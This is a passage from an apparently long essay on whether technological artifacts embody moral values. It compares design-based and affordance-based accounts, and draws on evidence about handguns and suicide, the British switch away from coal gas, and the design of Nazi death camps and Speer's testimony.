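To embody a value, an artifact must also serve that value because it was designed to. Suppose a company tries to make a heater safer by adding a warning light, but the light never works. The heater is safe anyway, because someone happened to buy a cheap heating element that can't get very hot. The heater doesn't embody safety, because the company's efforts to make it safe aren't the reason it is safe.

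The chapter's main example is a sea dike, which keeps the sea from flooding low-lying land. Van de Poel and Kroes consider the safety of the people living there valuable for its own sake. They think the dike's function is hard to separate from this value because the design requirements and legal standards for dikes are about safety. Cutting bread, by contrast, may help to keep someone healthy, but health isn't part of a bread knife's function, and nobody designs an ordinary bread knife to achieve it.

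The contrast depends partly on how we describe the function. Someone could say that a dike is only for holding back water and that safety is a further benefit, as health is of sliced bread. Van de Poel and Kroes come close to this problem when they discuss the hygrometer, an instrument that measures humidity. They deny that its function is to protect paintings, even if a museum uses it for that, but add that this might be the function of a "museum hygrometer", if there were such a thing. Their appeal to design standards is the best answer, because it doesn't leave the description up to whoever is arguing. Engineers would have trouble deciding how high to build a dike without considering the people behind it.

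A value can also get into a design without being part of the artifact's function. A chemical plant is for making chemicals, but engineers can design it so that accidents are unlikely. Van de Poel and Kroes treat Moses's overpasses similarly, though they know that Winner's story is disputed and accept it only for the sake of argument. In that story, the function of the overpasses is to carry one road over another, and keeping Black bus passengers from the beach is a side effect that Moses intended. They conclude that the overpasses embody racism, and that people have reason to disapprove of both the overpasses and Moses. If the overpasses had been too high to stop a bus, only his intentions would have deserved disapproval.

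This shows that the height of the overpasses matters, but Pitt can say it matters only because it let Moses do what he wanted. Similarly, a murder is worse than a failed attempt, but we don't blame the bullet for the difference.

### Intended, embodied and realized value

The account distinguishes three kinds of value that people often confuse. The intended value is the one the designers want the artifact to serve. The embodied value is the one it serves, because of its design, when people use it properly. The realized value is the one its actual use brings about.

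Suppose a government orders a dike to protect a town. If the engineers miscalculate and build one that would collapse in the first big storm, the dike doesn't embody safety, even though they intended it to. If they build a good dike but the town leaves a floodgate open during a storm, the dike still embodies safety, but it doesn't keep the town safe.

These distinctions help with the problem of the wrong kind of reason. Good intentions are a reason to praise the designers, and good results may be a reason to praise careful users or to be grateful for luck. Only an embodied value is supposed to give people a reason that comes from the artifact.

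Van de Poel and Kroes suggest finding out what value an artifact embodies by looking at what happens when people use it properly. They borrow the idea that anyone who designs an artifact also designs, or at least assumes, a plan for using it. But they admit that proper use may lead to different results in different places, and that designers could embody a value by describing an eccentric or unrealistic kind of proper use. For example, a manufacturer could announce that the proper way to use its wobbly ladder is with two helpers and a safety harness. The ladder might then embody safety even though the announcement would do little to protect the people who actually climb it.

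Researchers have since applied the three terms to AI. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences on AI and society, found that the intended values the articles mentioned most often were transparency, fairness and accountability. It also describes cases where the realized value differed from the intended one. For example, designers may make an AI system explain its outputs so that people can tell when to trust it, but the explanations may lead people to trust it without good reason. Pitt could accept this finding, because it only compares what designers wanted with what happened. He objects only to embodied value, which is supposed to be in the artifact itself.

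### Harms that nobody intended

The account has trouble with harms that designers cause by accident, which include Winner's better examples. If an artifact embodies only what its designers designed it for, then a bus with high steps doesn't embody the exclusion of disabled people, because hardly anyone meant to exclude them. The tomato harvester doesn't embody the concentration of farming either.

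In a footnote, van de Poel and Kroes say that their conditions are sufficient and that it remains to be seen whether they are necessary. So they haven't ruled out that the bus embodies exclusion, or that the bread knife embodies health or killing. They can rule out the claims about the knife only by treating the conditions as necessary, which would rule out the claim about the bus too.

Defenders of the account also answer that once designers learn that an artifact regularly does harm, they have a duty to change it and can no longer excuse themselves by saying that they didn't intend the harm. If they do nothing, the artifact fails to embody a good value it ought to embody. On this view, the bus fails to embody accessibility rather than embodying exclusion.

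This answer reasonably describes what the designers should do. But a frying pan doesn't embody accessibility either, and nobody objects to that. The bus is different because the people who make buses owe something to disabled passengers. Pitt could agree, since this is a claim about people. The answer also gives us no way to criticize the bus before someone notices the problem, even though the bus is already keeping people at home.

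### Design histories and changing values

Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, reports and accepts two further objections that Klenk makes to the account. The first is that nobody can tell what an artifact embodies without knowing what its designers intended. Users can't observe intentions, and can't reliably infer them from the artifact, because different intentions could produce the same features. Design documents help, but they can conflict. Suppose one engineer designs a device and records its purpose, and another makes an identical device for a completely different purpose and records that. The devices have different design histories, and Klenk thinks the account gives no way to decide which history counts.

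Van de Poel and Kroes could answer that each device has the history of its own maker. Two identical objects could then embody different values, much as a perfect forgery of a rare stamp is worth less than the original. So the account could still be true despite the objection, but it can be hard to apply, particularly when a manufacturer has a reason to hide what a feature is for. This is less of a problem for dikes, because the purpose of a wall between a town and the sea is easy to guess.

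Klenk's second objection is that, on this account, embodied values could never change. Nobody can change what the designers intended, so the value is fixed from the start. At most, the artifact can lose its ability to serve that value, and then it embodies nothing. But people often put old artifacts to new uses. A wall that a town built to keep out its enemies may now be a place where people go for walks.

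Van de Poel and Kroes have a partial answer, because on their view designing an artifact includes planning how people will use it. If the town puts benches and signs on the wall and invites people to walk there, it has arguably redesigned the wall without moving a stone. But if people just start walking on it, nobody has redesigned it. The wall then still embodies defense, and the pleasure people get from it is only a realized value.

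The objection is also easy to confuse with a different kind of change, in the values that people apply to technology. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2023) describes several ways this happens. Sometimes a new value appears, as sustainability did in the twentieth century. People can also discover that an old value is relevant. Engineers designed wind turbines mainly for sustainability, but health became relevant too when studies found that the noise could harm people living nearby. Priorities can also change. Car designers used to concentrate on protecting drivers and passengers, and have gradually paid more attention to cyclists and pedestrians.

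People may also come to understand a value differently. They used to think of privacy mostly as having a space of their own, and now they often think of it as control over data. But when some people began wearing Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, others felt it intruded on them even when it wasn't recording. Finally, the value may stay the same while the requirements change, as when the European Union outlawed battery cages to improve animal welfare.

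In most of these cases, the artifact could embody the same value as before while people judged it by a different standard. An old car that protects its driver well still does so, but people now expect more than that from a car. So van de Poel and Kroes can explain many apparent changes in an artifact's values as changes in what people expect of it. The wall is harder for them to explain, because people found a new use for it without changing their minds about defense.

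Van der Weij and colleagues recommend that engineers test prototypes, monitor products after release and make them easy to adapt. They also suggest leaving some choices to users, for example with a thermostat that people can adjust by hand if they come to care more about saving energy. This seems sensible, but it makes the value that the thermostat embodies harder to identify. If the thermostat serves comfort and conservation equally well, depending on who sets it, Pitt could reasonably say that it has no value of its own.

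Tollon adds an objection that supports Pitt's view. If designers' intentions determine an artifact's value, the value seems to be in the designers' minds, and it makes little sense to say that the artifact embodies it. Van de Poel and Kroes would reply that intentions aren't enough, because the artifact also has to work. But if two bridges are equally low and only one embodies racism, the difference still seems to come from the designers' intentions.

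### Values as possibilities for action

Klenk's alternative relies on affordances rather than the designers' intentions. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea of an affordance to describe what an environment offers an animal. For example, a desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to a small animal. A staircase affords climbing, but at a party it may also afford sitting. According to Tollon, Klenk holds that an artifact embodies a value if it enables valuable actions, and that its affordances make some actions more likely than others.

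This avoids all three problems. A bus whose steps keep someone in a wheelchair from boarding excludes people even if nobody intended it to. Users don't need to know the design history, since they can watch what people do with the artifact. An artifact can also come to embody a new value when the people around it change, so the old town wall can now embody whatever value a walk has.

A defender of neutrality might object that this puts the value in the users, not the artifact. Klenk answers that an affordance is response-dependent, meaning it depends partly on how people respond to the thing. He compares it to color. A tomato is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light, but it stays red in a dark cupboard. Similarly, a staircase affords climbing even when nobody is on it. On Klenk's account, the values in an overpass are at least somewhat like colors, which is his answer to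 Pitt, who asked his opponents whether those values have colors.

The comparison works less well when people differ. Most people see the same tomato as red, but the same steps allow one person to board and not another. Klenk can say that the steps have both properties, each in relation to a different group. This is more objective than the case of Pitt's football stadium, where people just had different opinions about what it stood for, because whether a man in a wheelchair can get up the steps isn't a matter of opinion.

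Klenk also has to connect actions to values. He argues that artifacts can encourage dispositions, some of which are valuable in themselves. Curiosity, for example, helps people find things out but also seems worth having for its own sake. Affordances are among the conditions that make such dispositions possible, and Klenk thinks these conditions can be valuable in themselves too.

This last step is the weakest part of his argument. A microscope may encourage a child's curiosity, but it doesn't follow that the microscope is valuable for its own sake. It may just be a good means of encouraging curiosity, which is valuable for its own sake, and everyone agrees that artifacts are useful as means. Klenk would need to explain why encouraging curiosity makes an artifact valuable for its own sake when cutting bread doesn't.

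The argument also seems to apply to things that aren't artifacts. A cave affords shelter and a cliff affords falling, so they would embody values too. Klenk could accept this, since he only needs to show that artifacts embody values, not that nothing else does. But to distinguish the harvester from a late frost, as Winner needs to, Klenk would have to add that people chose the harvester's features.

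### Is an affordance in the artifact?

Psychologists disagree about where affordances are, and Koutamanis lists several definitions. Anthony Chemero defines an affordance as a relation between an animal's abilities and the features of its surroundings, rather than a property of either. Another definition treats it as a property of the animal and its environment taken together. If either definition is right, a value that consists in an affordance isn't strictly *in* the artifact.

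This may not matter much, since a stamp's rarity is also a relation. But it makes Klenk's conclusion a weaker objection to Pitt, who can agree that steps and wheelchairs together produce an unfair result.

Recent work on affordances often makes a more modest claim. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), citing Klenk, holds that an affordance comes from the relationship between an object and its user, not from either alone. The paper recommends the idea because it explains how technology influences what people notice and do without attributing intentions or moral beliefs to technology. This explains why artifacts *matter* morally, which Pitt could accept.

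Gal (2025), in *Design's Ontology*, goes further in Klenk's direction. Gal explains design through affordances and emergent properties, with an emphasis on how a design looks, and rejects the views that a design is whatever its designer intended or whatever its function requires. This is a theory of what design is, not of how values get into it. But if it is right, van de Poel and Kroes are wrong to define artifacts by both functions and intentions.

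### Does everything embody countless values?

Klenk's account also seems to give artifacts too many values. A bread knife affords slicing bread, opening parcels, carving wood and stabbing people. If it embodies the good or bad in every action it makes possible, it embodies generosity, thrift, creativity, murder and much else. Pitt could then repeat his objection that singling out one of these values is arbitrary. Van de Poel and Kroes avoid this problem by counting only what the knife was designed for.

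Klenk can begin by saying that an affordance makes an action more likely, not just possible, but this claim needs a baseline. Compared with having nothing sharp at all, almost any knife makes stabbing more likely. A more useful baseline is another design that does the same job. A bread knife with a blunt end cuts bread as well as a pointed one but is worse for stabbing. So the pointed end makes stabbing somewhat more likely without helping to cut bread, and that would be a reason to object to it.

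Tollon proposes two refinements. The first is that an affordance means more to some people than to others. A glass of water affords drinking to everyone, but a thirsty person is more drawn to drink from it than someone who has just had three glasses. A path may be just a way out of the forest to a lost hiker, but the way home to someone who grew up nearby. This is good psychology, but it lengthens the list of values, because each person's history adds to it.

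His other refinement is to grade affordances by their force. An AK-47 and a handgun both afford killing, but Tollon thinks the AK-47 affords it much more strongly. This shortens the list, since most of a knife's affordances have very little force. But he ranks the guns this way partly because people designed the AK-47 to be as lethal as possible, while a small handgun is arguably only for self-defense. That brings back the designers' intentions, which the affordance account was supposed to do without. If force means only how likely a gun is to lead to a killing, it isn't clear that the AK-47 has more of it, because a handgun is easier to carry and hide.

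Davis's *How Artifacts Afford* offers a finer scale, on which an artifact may request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, depending on the user and the circumstances. In these terms, a bread knife merely allows stabbing, while a high bar across a bench refuses lying down. If we ignore what an artifact merely allows, most of the knife's supposed values disappear.

Pitt could correctly object that there is no exact point at which allowing becomes encouraging. Some cases are still clear, just as some men are clearly tall even though there is no exact height at which a man becomes tall. Grading therefore answers his objection for simple artifacts with a few strong effects, but less well for a smartphone, which strongly encourages many different things.

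### Five artifacts compared

The table applies both accounts to five artifacts, assuming that the design conditions are necessary and that Winner's story about the overpasses is true. It excludes anything that an artifact merely allows.

| Artifact | Does it embody a moral value by design? | Does it embody one through its affordances? |
|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Yes, safety. Engineers designed it to protect people from floods, and it can. | Yes. It lets people live and work on low land without drowning. |
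| Bread knife | No. Its designers wanted it to cut bread, which has no moral value for its own sake. | Not much. It encourages cutting bread and only allows stabbing. |
| Low overpass | Yes, racism. Moses wanted to keep Black bus passengers away, and chose a height that would. | Yes, exclusion. It blocks the trip for people who depend on buses, whatever Moses wanted. |
| Tomato harvester | No, as far as inequality is concerned. Nobody designed it to drive out small growers. | Yes, inequality. Its size and price make it much more useful to large farms. |
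| Bench with dividers that prevent sleeping | It depends. Yes if the designers wanted to keep homeless people away, and no if they only wanted to help people stand up. | Yes, exclusion, for people who have nowhere else to lie down. It may also embody consideration for people who need help standing up. |

The dike fits the affordance account less neatly than the table suggests. An affordance is a possibility for action, but a dike protects people even when they do nothing. Klenk therefore has to count what the dike lets people do, such as farm the land behind it or build houses where a dike failure would be disastrous. So on his account the dike may embody some danger as well as safety, even though no engineer intended the danger.

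The two accounts agree about Winner's overpasses, though for different reasons. They disagree about the two planners who build identical low overpasses with different aims. Van de Poel and Kroes can say that only the overpass meant to keep Black bus passengers away embodies racism. Klenk has to treat the two alike, because they afford the same things to the same people. Someone waiting for a bus to the beach has the same reason to want either one torn down, which fits Klenk's account better.

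The affordance account is closer to Winner's point about the harvester, because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the result. It also allows the verdict to change with circumstances, for example if small growers can rent the machine.

The bench is the hardest of the five to judge. Van de Poel and Kroes would need to know why the designers added the dividers, and a city may have had several reasons or may not admit to the main one. Klenk doesn't need to know this, but he has to weigh a homeless person who can't lie down against an elderly person who can now stand up more easily. His account describes how the dividers affect each person but not which effect matters more, and observing the bench for longer won't settle that.

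## Whether artifacts change what people choose, and what that proves

Klenk assumes that artifacts make some actions more likely than others. Whether they do is partly a question of fact, and people have argued about it most over guns. The National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, answers with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". *On Guns and other Devices* uses the slogan as its example of the belief that technologies are neutral, and Pitt put a version of it in the title of his chapter.

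The slogan can mean that guns don't fire themselves, which nobody disputes, or that the shooter deserves the blame and the gun doesn't. Pitt means the second. Miller quotes him as writing that machines "don't make you do anything" and that "You can't blame the machine." But people who use the slogan against gun control usually also need to claim that about as many people would die if guns were harder to get. That claim could be false even if the shooter deserves all the blame. Similarly, if someone throws a lit match into a barn, whether the hay burns depends on how dry it is, though the person is at fault either way.

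Miller disagrees with Pitt's claim that machines never make people do anything. A wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbors walk around it, and an uncomfortable toilet seat at work gets employees back to their desks sooner. The wall takes away an option and the seat makes one less pleasant. A gun mostly adds an option, so these examples don't show that having a gun changes what its owner chooses.

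*On Guns and other Devices* argues from history that guns matter for more than individual crimes. On the American frontier people called them "equalizers", because a weak man with a gun could beat a strong one. In seventeenth-century Japan, the essay suggests, the government suppressed guns because aristocrats ruled partly through their skill with the sword, and an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai. If that is right, Japan's rulers thought the weapon itself mattered, not only the character of the person holding it. But the essay also says that guns become a source of disorder once a country has got rid of its aristocrats and colonizers, so their equalizing effect depended on the kind of society they were in.

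### Does a gun change the person holding it?

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks it does. In a passage Miller quotes, Verbeek writes that a gun "helps to define situations and agents" by offering possibilities for action. It turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and his adversary into a potential victim. When one person shoots another, Verbeek attributes the agency to the person and the gun together.

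The French sociologist Bruno Latour, whom Oxford University Press' *The Ethics of Artifacts* discusses alongside Winner, had used the same example. In his view, the person and the gun act in combination, not separately, and the combination may have a goal that the person didn't have before. Someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may, with a gun in hand, want to kill him.

Miller objects that people's experiences of carrying a gun differ. He carried an M-16 for about three years in a noncombat military role, and says it felt like carrying a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it. Miller asks which experience is more valid, and how someone who has never carried a gun could tell. He means this as a friendly warning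 to Verbeek's followers, who rely on descriptions of experience.

Verbeek could fairly answer that the two men were in different situations, since Canada had many adversaries and Miller had none. But then the effect depends on the situation as much as on the gun. Also, neither man can tell from memory what he would have done without a gun.

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, object to Verbeek's larger conclusion that moral agency is spread over people and artifacts. One of his premises is that technologies have "intentionality", meaning that they encourage certain uses. For example, a fountain pen is slow, so the writer thinks each sentence through, while a word processor makes it easy to go back and change words. Peterson and Spahn reply that a path through an Alpine valley also steers people, but nobody thinks the path intends anything. They seem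 right, but Verbeek's observation about the pen can still be true, because a thing can influence what someone writes without intending to. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, suggests calling artifacts "moral factors", a more modest term than "moral agents".

### How decent people can end up doing harm

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues against neutrality by disputing the thesis that a new technology can do more harm than good only if its users have "vicious" preferences or act out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if people deserve condemnation just for having it, such as a wish to hurt an innocent person. Ordinary failings, such as impatience or an unwillingness to keep making large sacrifices for strangers, don't count. His argument doesn't rely on what guns feel like or on whether artifacts are agents.

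His model comes from economics. An invention reduces the money, time, effort or emotional strain needed to do something. People tend to do more of whatever has become easier in these ways compared with their other options. Morrow imagines a theater lover named Iris who lives three hours from New York. A Broadway show is worth 10 points to her, a local show is worth 6, and each hour of travel subtracts 1 point. The six-hour round trip reduces Broadway's value to 10 − 6 = 4, so she sees the local show. If a new train cuts the journey to one hour each way, Broadway is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and she goes. She chooses differently because of the train, even though it hasn't controlled her or changed her tastes.

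The same mechanism can lead a whole group to a bad result. Morrow's example is industrial fishing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten boats share a bay where the fish can replace 100 tons a year. With the old nets, each boat can catch at most 8 tons, so the fleet never takes more than 80 and the fish don't run out. Then someone invents a net that can catch 20 tons a year. If every boat stopped at 10, all the owners would be better off for good. But an owner who takes 20 gets all of the extra 10 tons, while the loss of fish falls on all ten boats. Every owner has this incentive, and if they all follow it, they take 200 tons a year. Before long there are so few fish that each boat catches only 5 tons a year.

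Once most of the others are overfishing, an owner who holds back gives up half his catch without saving the bay, because the other nine boats still take 180 tons. Everyone ends up worse off than they were with the old nets. None of the owners wanted to ruin the bay, and all of them may have understood what was happening.

A defender of neutrality could say that the owners were selfish, and that selfishness is a vice. Morrow replies that morality doesn't require people to keep sacrificing income when the sacrifice achieves nothing. He adds that even if such self-interest is a fault, nearly everyone has it, so blaming it for the result would be like blaming a toxic insecticide's harm on how easily people are poisoned. His first reply is stronger, because the second would let almost any harm count as a background condition if enough people were willing to do it.

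The defender could also blame the lack of a fishing quota. A quota would have saved the bay, but nobody needed one before the new net.

Morrow's other example, television, involves one person's choices over time. Learning an instrument or a language is often dull at first and rewarding years later, while television is enjoyable right away. People who give too much weight to the present may watch television on evenings when they would otherwise have practiced, and be worse off in the long run. Morrow calls this a psychological foible and doubts that it is a moral failing.

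If Morrow is right, a technology's bad effects don't always come from bad or ignorant users. But the neutrality thesis he rejects is different from Pitt's, which is that artifacts don't contain values. Morrow points out that on his definition of neutrality even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral, since nobody would have built or used them without vicious preferences. The fishing net does not, because decent people do harm with it. Yet someone looking for evil values *in* artifacts would surely put the gas chambers first. Pitt can agree with everything Morrow says about incentives and still deny that the net contains a value.

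### Artifacts and the range of possible actions

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers had proposed something similar in 2009, and Morrow thinks his model makes their idea more precise. Illies and Meijers use "action scheme" to mean the set of actions open to someone in a given situation, together with how attractive each one is. They argue that artifacts, though never responsible for anything, are morally relevant because they change action schemes. A mobile phone, for example, lets a traveler call home from a remote place.

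New options can also create new duties. Peterson and Spahn explain that nobody has a duty to do what is impossible, so making something possible can make it obligatory. Miller gives the example of sprint races in the early years of the modern Olympics, when judges picked the winner by eye. Soon after photo-finish cameras became available, judges had a duty to use them. The camera changed what counted as judging a race responsibly, without forcing anyone to do anything.

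Illies and Meijers go further and argue that one situation can be morally better than another because people in it have a good option that people in the other lack. Peterson and Spahn reject this. They imagine that the Nazis had also had a much less painful poison gas and had never used it. Having that option would not have made the situation better, and refusing it might have made their actions worse. They also say that a clean source of energy does not make a situation better if nobody will ever use it. In their view, only actions can be right or wrong, and an action scheme is valuable only as a means to good actions.

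This objection succeeds against the claim that an unused option always makes things better. But options can matter to people who don't take them. A wheelchair user who stays home today may still be better off in a city where he could have caught the bus, because he can make plans and doesn't depend on other people for every trip. Peterson and Spahn could reply that here too the option is valuable only as a means to something else, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

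They also argue that the proposal covers too much. Modern sailboats give someone who wants to sail from Syracuse to Athens better options, but a storm or a new volcanic island also changes that person's options. Winner's frost raises the same problem. Engineers choose what they build, but that doesn't show that the boat has a moral property the island lacks.

### Does availability change how many people die?

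Suicide is a good test of the claim that weapons make no difference, because people often assume that someone who wants to die will find another way. If that were generally true, access to a gun would affect the method people used but not the number of deaths.

Studdert, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California*, linked voter rolls, handgun transfer records and death records for 26.3 million adults with no earlier handgun purchase on record. They followed them for up to twelve years, between October 2004 and the end of 2016, during which 676,425 acquired a handgun and 17,894 of the whole group died by suicide.

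The table compares handgun owners with nonowners of the same sex. Each figure is a hazard ratio, the rate among owners divided by the rate among nonowners, so 1 means no difference. The researchers adjusted for age, race, neighborhood and known ownership of rifles or shotguns.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide by any method | 3.34 | 7.16 |
| Suicide by firearm | 7.82 | 35.15 |
| Suicide by other methods | 0.64 | 1.01 |

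If handguns had only replaced other methods, the figures for suicide by any method would be close to 1. Before adjustment, men who owned handguns had a rate of suicide by other methods about 3 per 100,000 a year lower than that of other men, which may reflect a small amount of replacement, but their rate of suicide by firearm was 38 per 100,000 higher. Among women, handgun owners and non-owners had about the same rate of suicide by other methods.

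Owners might have differed from nonowners in some way that made them more likely to die by suicide even without a gun. Most obviously, some may have bought a handgun intending to kill themselves, which probably explains part of the very high rate in the first weeks after purchase. But 52 percent of the owners' firearm suicides came more than a year after they first acquired a handgun, and it is less plausible that all of those owners bought one with that intention.

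Studdert and colleagues couldn't adjust for mental illness either. They cite national surveys in which gun owners and non-owners had similar rates of depression and suicide attempts. Because smokers and heavy drinkers are at higher risk of suicide, they also checked deaths from lung cancer and alcoholic liver disease, and found that owners had no higher rates of either. They calculate that an unmeasured factor could fully account for the overall result only if it raised the risk of suicide about sixfold and was about six times as common among owners.

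That is reassuring about the overall figure, but less so about the later years. Four to six years after purchase, the hazard ratio for suicide by firearm was only 1.58, and a much weaker hidden difference could produce that. Errors in the records, by contrast, probably made the measured difference between the groups too small, because some people whom the study counted as nonowners had guns that the state didn't know about.

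A later paper, *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders*, concerns court orders that temporarily remove guns from people at risk. It found that 88 percent of suicides among handgun owners involved a firearm, compared with 33 percent among nonowners. This is not independent confirmation, because the paper uses the same California cohort and covers largely the same people. Another later paper, *Association of medical conditions and firearm suicide among legal handgun purchasers*, compared California buyers with one another and found that those with a recent hospital visit for suicidal thoughts or an attempt had a much higher risk of firearm suicide. This supports half of the slogan, since the person's condition matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that buyers were more troubled than everyone else to begin with.

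A change in the British gas supply avoids the problem of who chooses to buy a gun, because households got the new gas whether or not anyone in them was at risk of suicide. British homes used to burn coal gas, which contained a lot of carbon monoxide. During the 1960s and 1970s the industry switched to less poisonous gas and then to natural gas, which contains almost none. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40 percent of them in 1963 and almost none by 1975. The total therefore fell by nearly as much as the number of gas suicides, which suggests that most of the people who would have used gas did not kill themselves another way.

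The British figures are national totals, so they can't show what any particular person would have done, and other things changed over those twelve years, including medical care. But suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time, which makes a general improvement a less likely explanation. The California study has a different weakness, since people chose to buy handguns but didn't choose the new gas. However, its researchers could compare individuals within the same neighborhoods and years. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that having a lethal means within reach changes how many people die.

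### What the defender of neutrality can still say

Peterson and Spahn accept that technology has enormous effects but still defend a weak version of neutrality. The strong version holds that artifacts are never moral agents, are never responsible for their effects, and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. The weak version keeps the first two claims but accepts that artifacts can affect the moral evaluation of an action.

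They give the example of a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nothing happens. The terrorist intends the same thing either way, but anyone who thinks consequences matter at all has to judge the two acts differently. Many people would still say that pressing the button on an empty suitcase is wrong, but they could agree that the mass killing is worse.

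Defenders of value neutrality concede very little by accepting that artifacts affect how we evaluate actions, because natural objects do too. We judge pushing a man at the edge of a cliff differently from pushing him on a lawn, but nobody concludes from this that the cliff has values.

Heyndels separates the senses of neutrality differently, by asking what "technology" refers to. It may mean an artifact, a process such as altering genes, or a whole system that includes people and organizations. The California study examined handguns within such a system, which included background checks and a ten-day wait before a buyer could collect the gun. Studdert and colleagues think the association might be larger in states without these rules. So even a very reliable estimate of the danger would describe the handgun together with the system around it.

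Heyndels also describes a weaker thesis, that artifacts embody values but the good and bad ones cancel out. A gun owner might say, for example, that a gun's protection offsets its danger. The suicide figures can't show whether this is true, because they cover only one kind of harm and none of the benefits. Heyndels doubts that anyone could calculate the balance, or that it would be zero for every artifact.

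| What "neutral" might mean | Does the evidence on handguns and gas count against it? |
|---|---|
| Having an artifact within reach makes no difference to what happens | Yes, strongly. |
| Artifacts do harm on balance only if users are vicious or ignorant | Not by itself. A buyer may not know the risk, so the fishing case is a better counterexample. |
| Artifacts never affect the moral evaluation of an action | Yes, if consequences matter. Leaving a gun with someone in crisis is worse than leaving a book. |
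| Artifacts are never moral agents | No. Coal gas made deaths more likely without doing anything on purpose. |
| Artifacts cannot contain values | No. Pitt can accept every figure and ask where in the gas the value was. |

This evidence can show how much more likely an artifact makes some action. To use it against Pitt, a critic needs a further premise, such as Klenk's account of embodied value, to establish that this effect amounts to a value.

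The gas supply is the best case for the critic of neutrality because it allows a comparison between two products that do the same job. Natural gas cooks as well as coal gas did, so the carbon monoxide in coal gas added danger without helping the cook. Someone could have judged coal gas the worse fuel for homes without knowing who lived in them. A defender of neutrality could reply, as with the bus with high steps, that this only means the suppliers should have replaced it. The argument is harder to make about handguns. A manufacturer can add a lock, but it can't remove the power to kill as the gas industry removed the carbon monoxide, because that power is much of the reason people buy handguns for protection.

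## Who is responsible when a design does harm

Pitt suspects that some people deny that artifacts are neutral so that they can blame machines. He gives the example of a car that crashes because its brakes fail. The brakes can't be at fault, but the owner may have neglected them, the manufacturer may have made them badly, or an inspector may have passed a car that he should have kept off the road. Pitt thinks that anyone who traces the failure back far enough will find a person to blame.

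More people can be at fault in the brakes example than the slogan in the title of Pitt's chapter suggests. "People kill" brings to mind the person who pulls the trigger, but the driver of the car may be the only one who did nothing wrong. So Pitt doesn't hold only users responsible, and a careless manufacturer can't use his view as a defense.

Miller replies that the neutrality thesis also helps people evade responsibility, because weapons companies and dealers use it to claim that they merely provide tools. He is right that they do, but their conclusion doesn't follow from it. Even if a gun contains no values, a dealer who sells one to a man he knows is planning a murder has done something wrong.

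Pitt worries that people will evade responsibility if we say artifacts carry values, but that doesn't follow either. If Moses built racism into his overpasses, that is a reason to blame him more. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, nobody can show that a design embodies a value without showing that its designers were aiming at that value. Klenk's account doesn't require this, so it allows that an innocent designer can produce a bad design. But a manufacturer who learns that a product is hurting people and keeps selling it is no longer innocent. Blaming a design also doesn't reduce the blame a person deserves, just as two people who steal something together are each fully to blame for the theft.

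### The design of the death camps

Katz (2005), in *On the neutrality of technology*, uses the Nazi death camps as a counterexample to neutrality. According to Miller, Katz argues that the builders designed evil into the camps, so these weren't neutral objects that people happened to use for evil. Besides the furnaces, Katz points to the gas chambers, which the designers made efficient at killing and easy to keep secret.

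An essay on Speer in The New Atlantis describes gas chambers with false hot-water spigots that helped deceive the victims, and roof openings for dropping in cyanide pellets. *Designers of Death*, a paper on engineering education, lists problems that engineers and architects worked on at Auschwitz-Birkenau. They had to ventilate the gas chambers, add staircases so that victims could walk straight in, extend the railroad closer to the chambers, and make it easier to move the bodies to the furnaces.

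A defender of neutrality could answer that most of these parts were ordinary. A fan from a gas chamber would have worked just as well in a laundry, and the staircase was like any other. The defender could add that a whole camp, with its guards and orders, isn't an artifact. Miller accepts that a camp includes people and procedures, but he and Katz make the stronger claim that even its bricks and iron parts can embody values. This is hard to believe of a single brick, but much more plausible of a finished gas chamber, because the false spigots and roof openings together have no decent purpose.

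Pitt could still say that the evil belonged to the builders. On either view, the details of the design are evidence against them. An engineer who has to shorten the route from a gas chamber to a furnace knows that it will be used to move corpses. He can't say that he only made a tool and left its use to others, because he needed to know how it would be used to design it.

The German firm Topf and Sons had made ovens for civilian crematoria before it supplied the camps, so its furnace makers also knew how to build for another purpose.

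### What Speer said about his technicians

Katz and Miller think a belief in neutrality made such work easier. Their main evidence comes from Albert Speer, Hitler's chief architect and, from 1942, his armaments minister. In his memoirs, which Miller quotes, Speer admits exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks. He says they had no scruples "because of what seems to be the moral neutrality of technology."

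Speer is an unreliable witness, however. Schröder (2016), in *Die (Nicht-)Verantwortung des Technikers*, a study of Speer's trial at Nuremberg and its press coverage, argues that his statements about technology were always tactical. In September 1944, Speer wrote to Hitler that his task was "unpolitical." At Nuremberg he cited the letter as evidence that his work had been purely technical, and in his memoirs he presented it as proof of how long he had clung to an illusion. Schröder instead places the letter in a power struggle with Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, in which Speer was fending off criticism from the Nazi Party. Speer also called only his *task* unpolitical and did not tell Hitler that he himself was.

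Speer gave the court two accounts of technology. In the first, technology was completely separate from politics, so a man who dealt only with technical matters had no share in political crimes. In the second, it had become an independent power that subjugated whole peoples. The two accounts seem incompatible, but each made Speer look less guilty. Miller worries about the first kind of evasion and Pitt about the second.

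Neither account saved him from conviction. Prosecutors pursued him for using forced laborers, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates in the arms industry while he was a minister, and the court sentenced him to twenty years in prison. He accepted general political responsibility for the regime but denied legal guilt. He also claimed not to have known about the extermination of the Jews, but The New Atlantis reports that many scholars no longer believe him. As far as historians know, he never designed a death chamber, so his remark about technicians doesn't come from experience of designing one.

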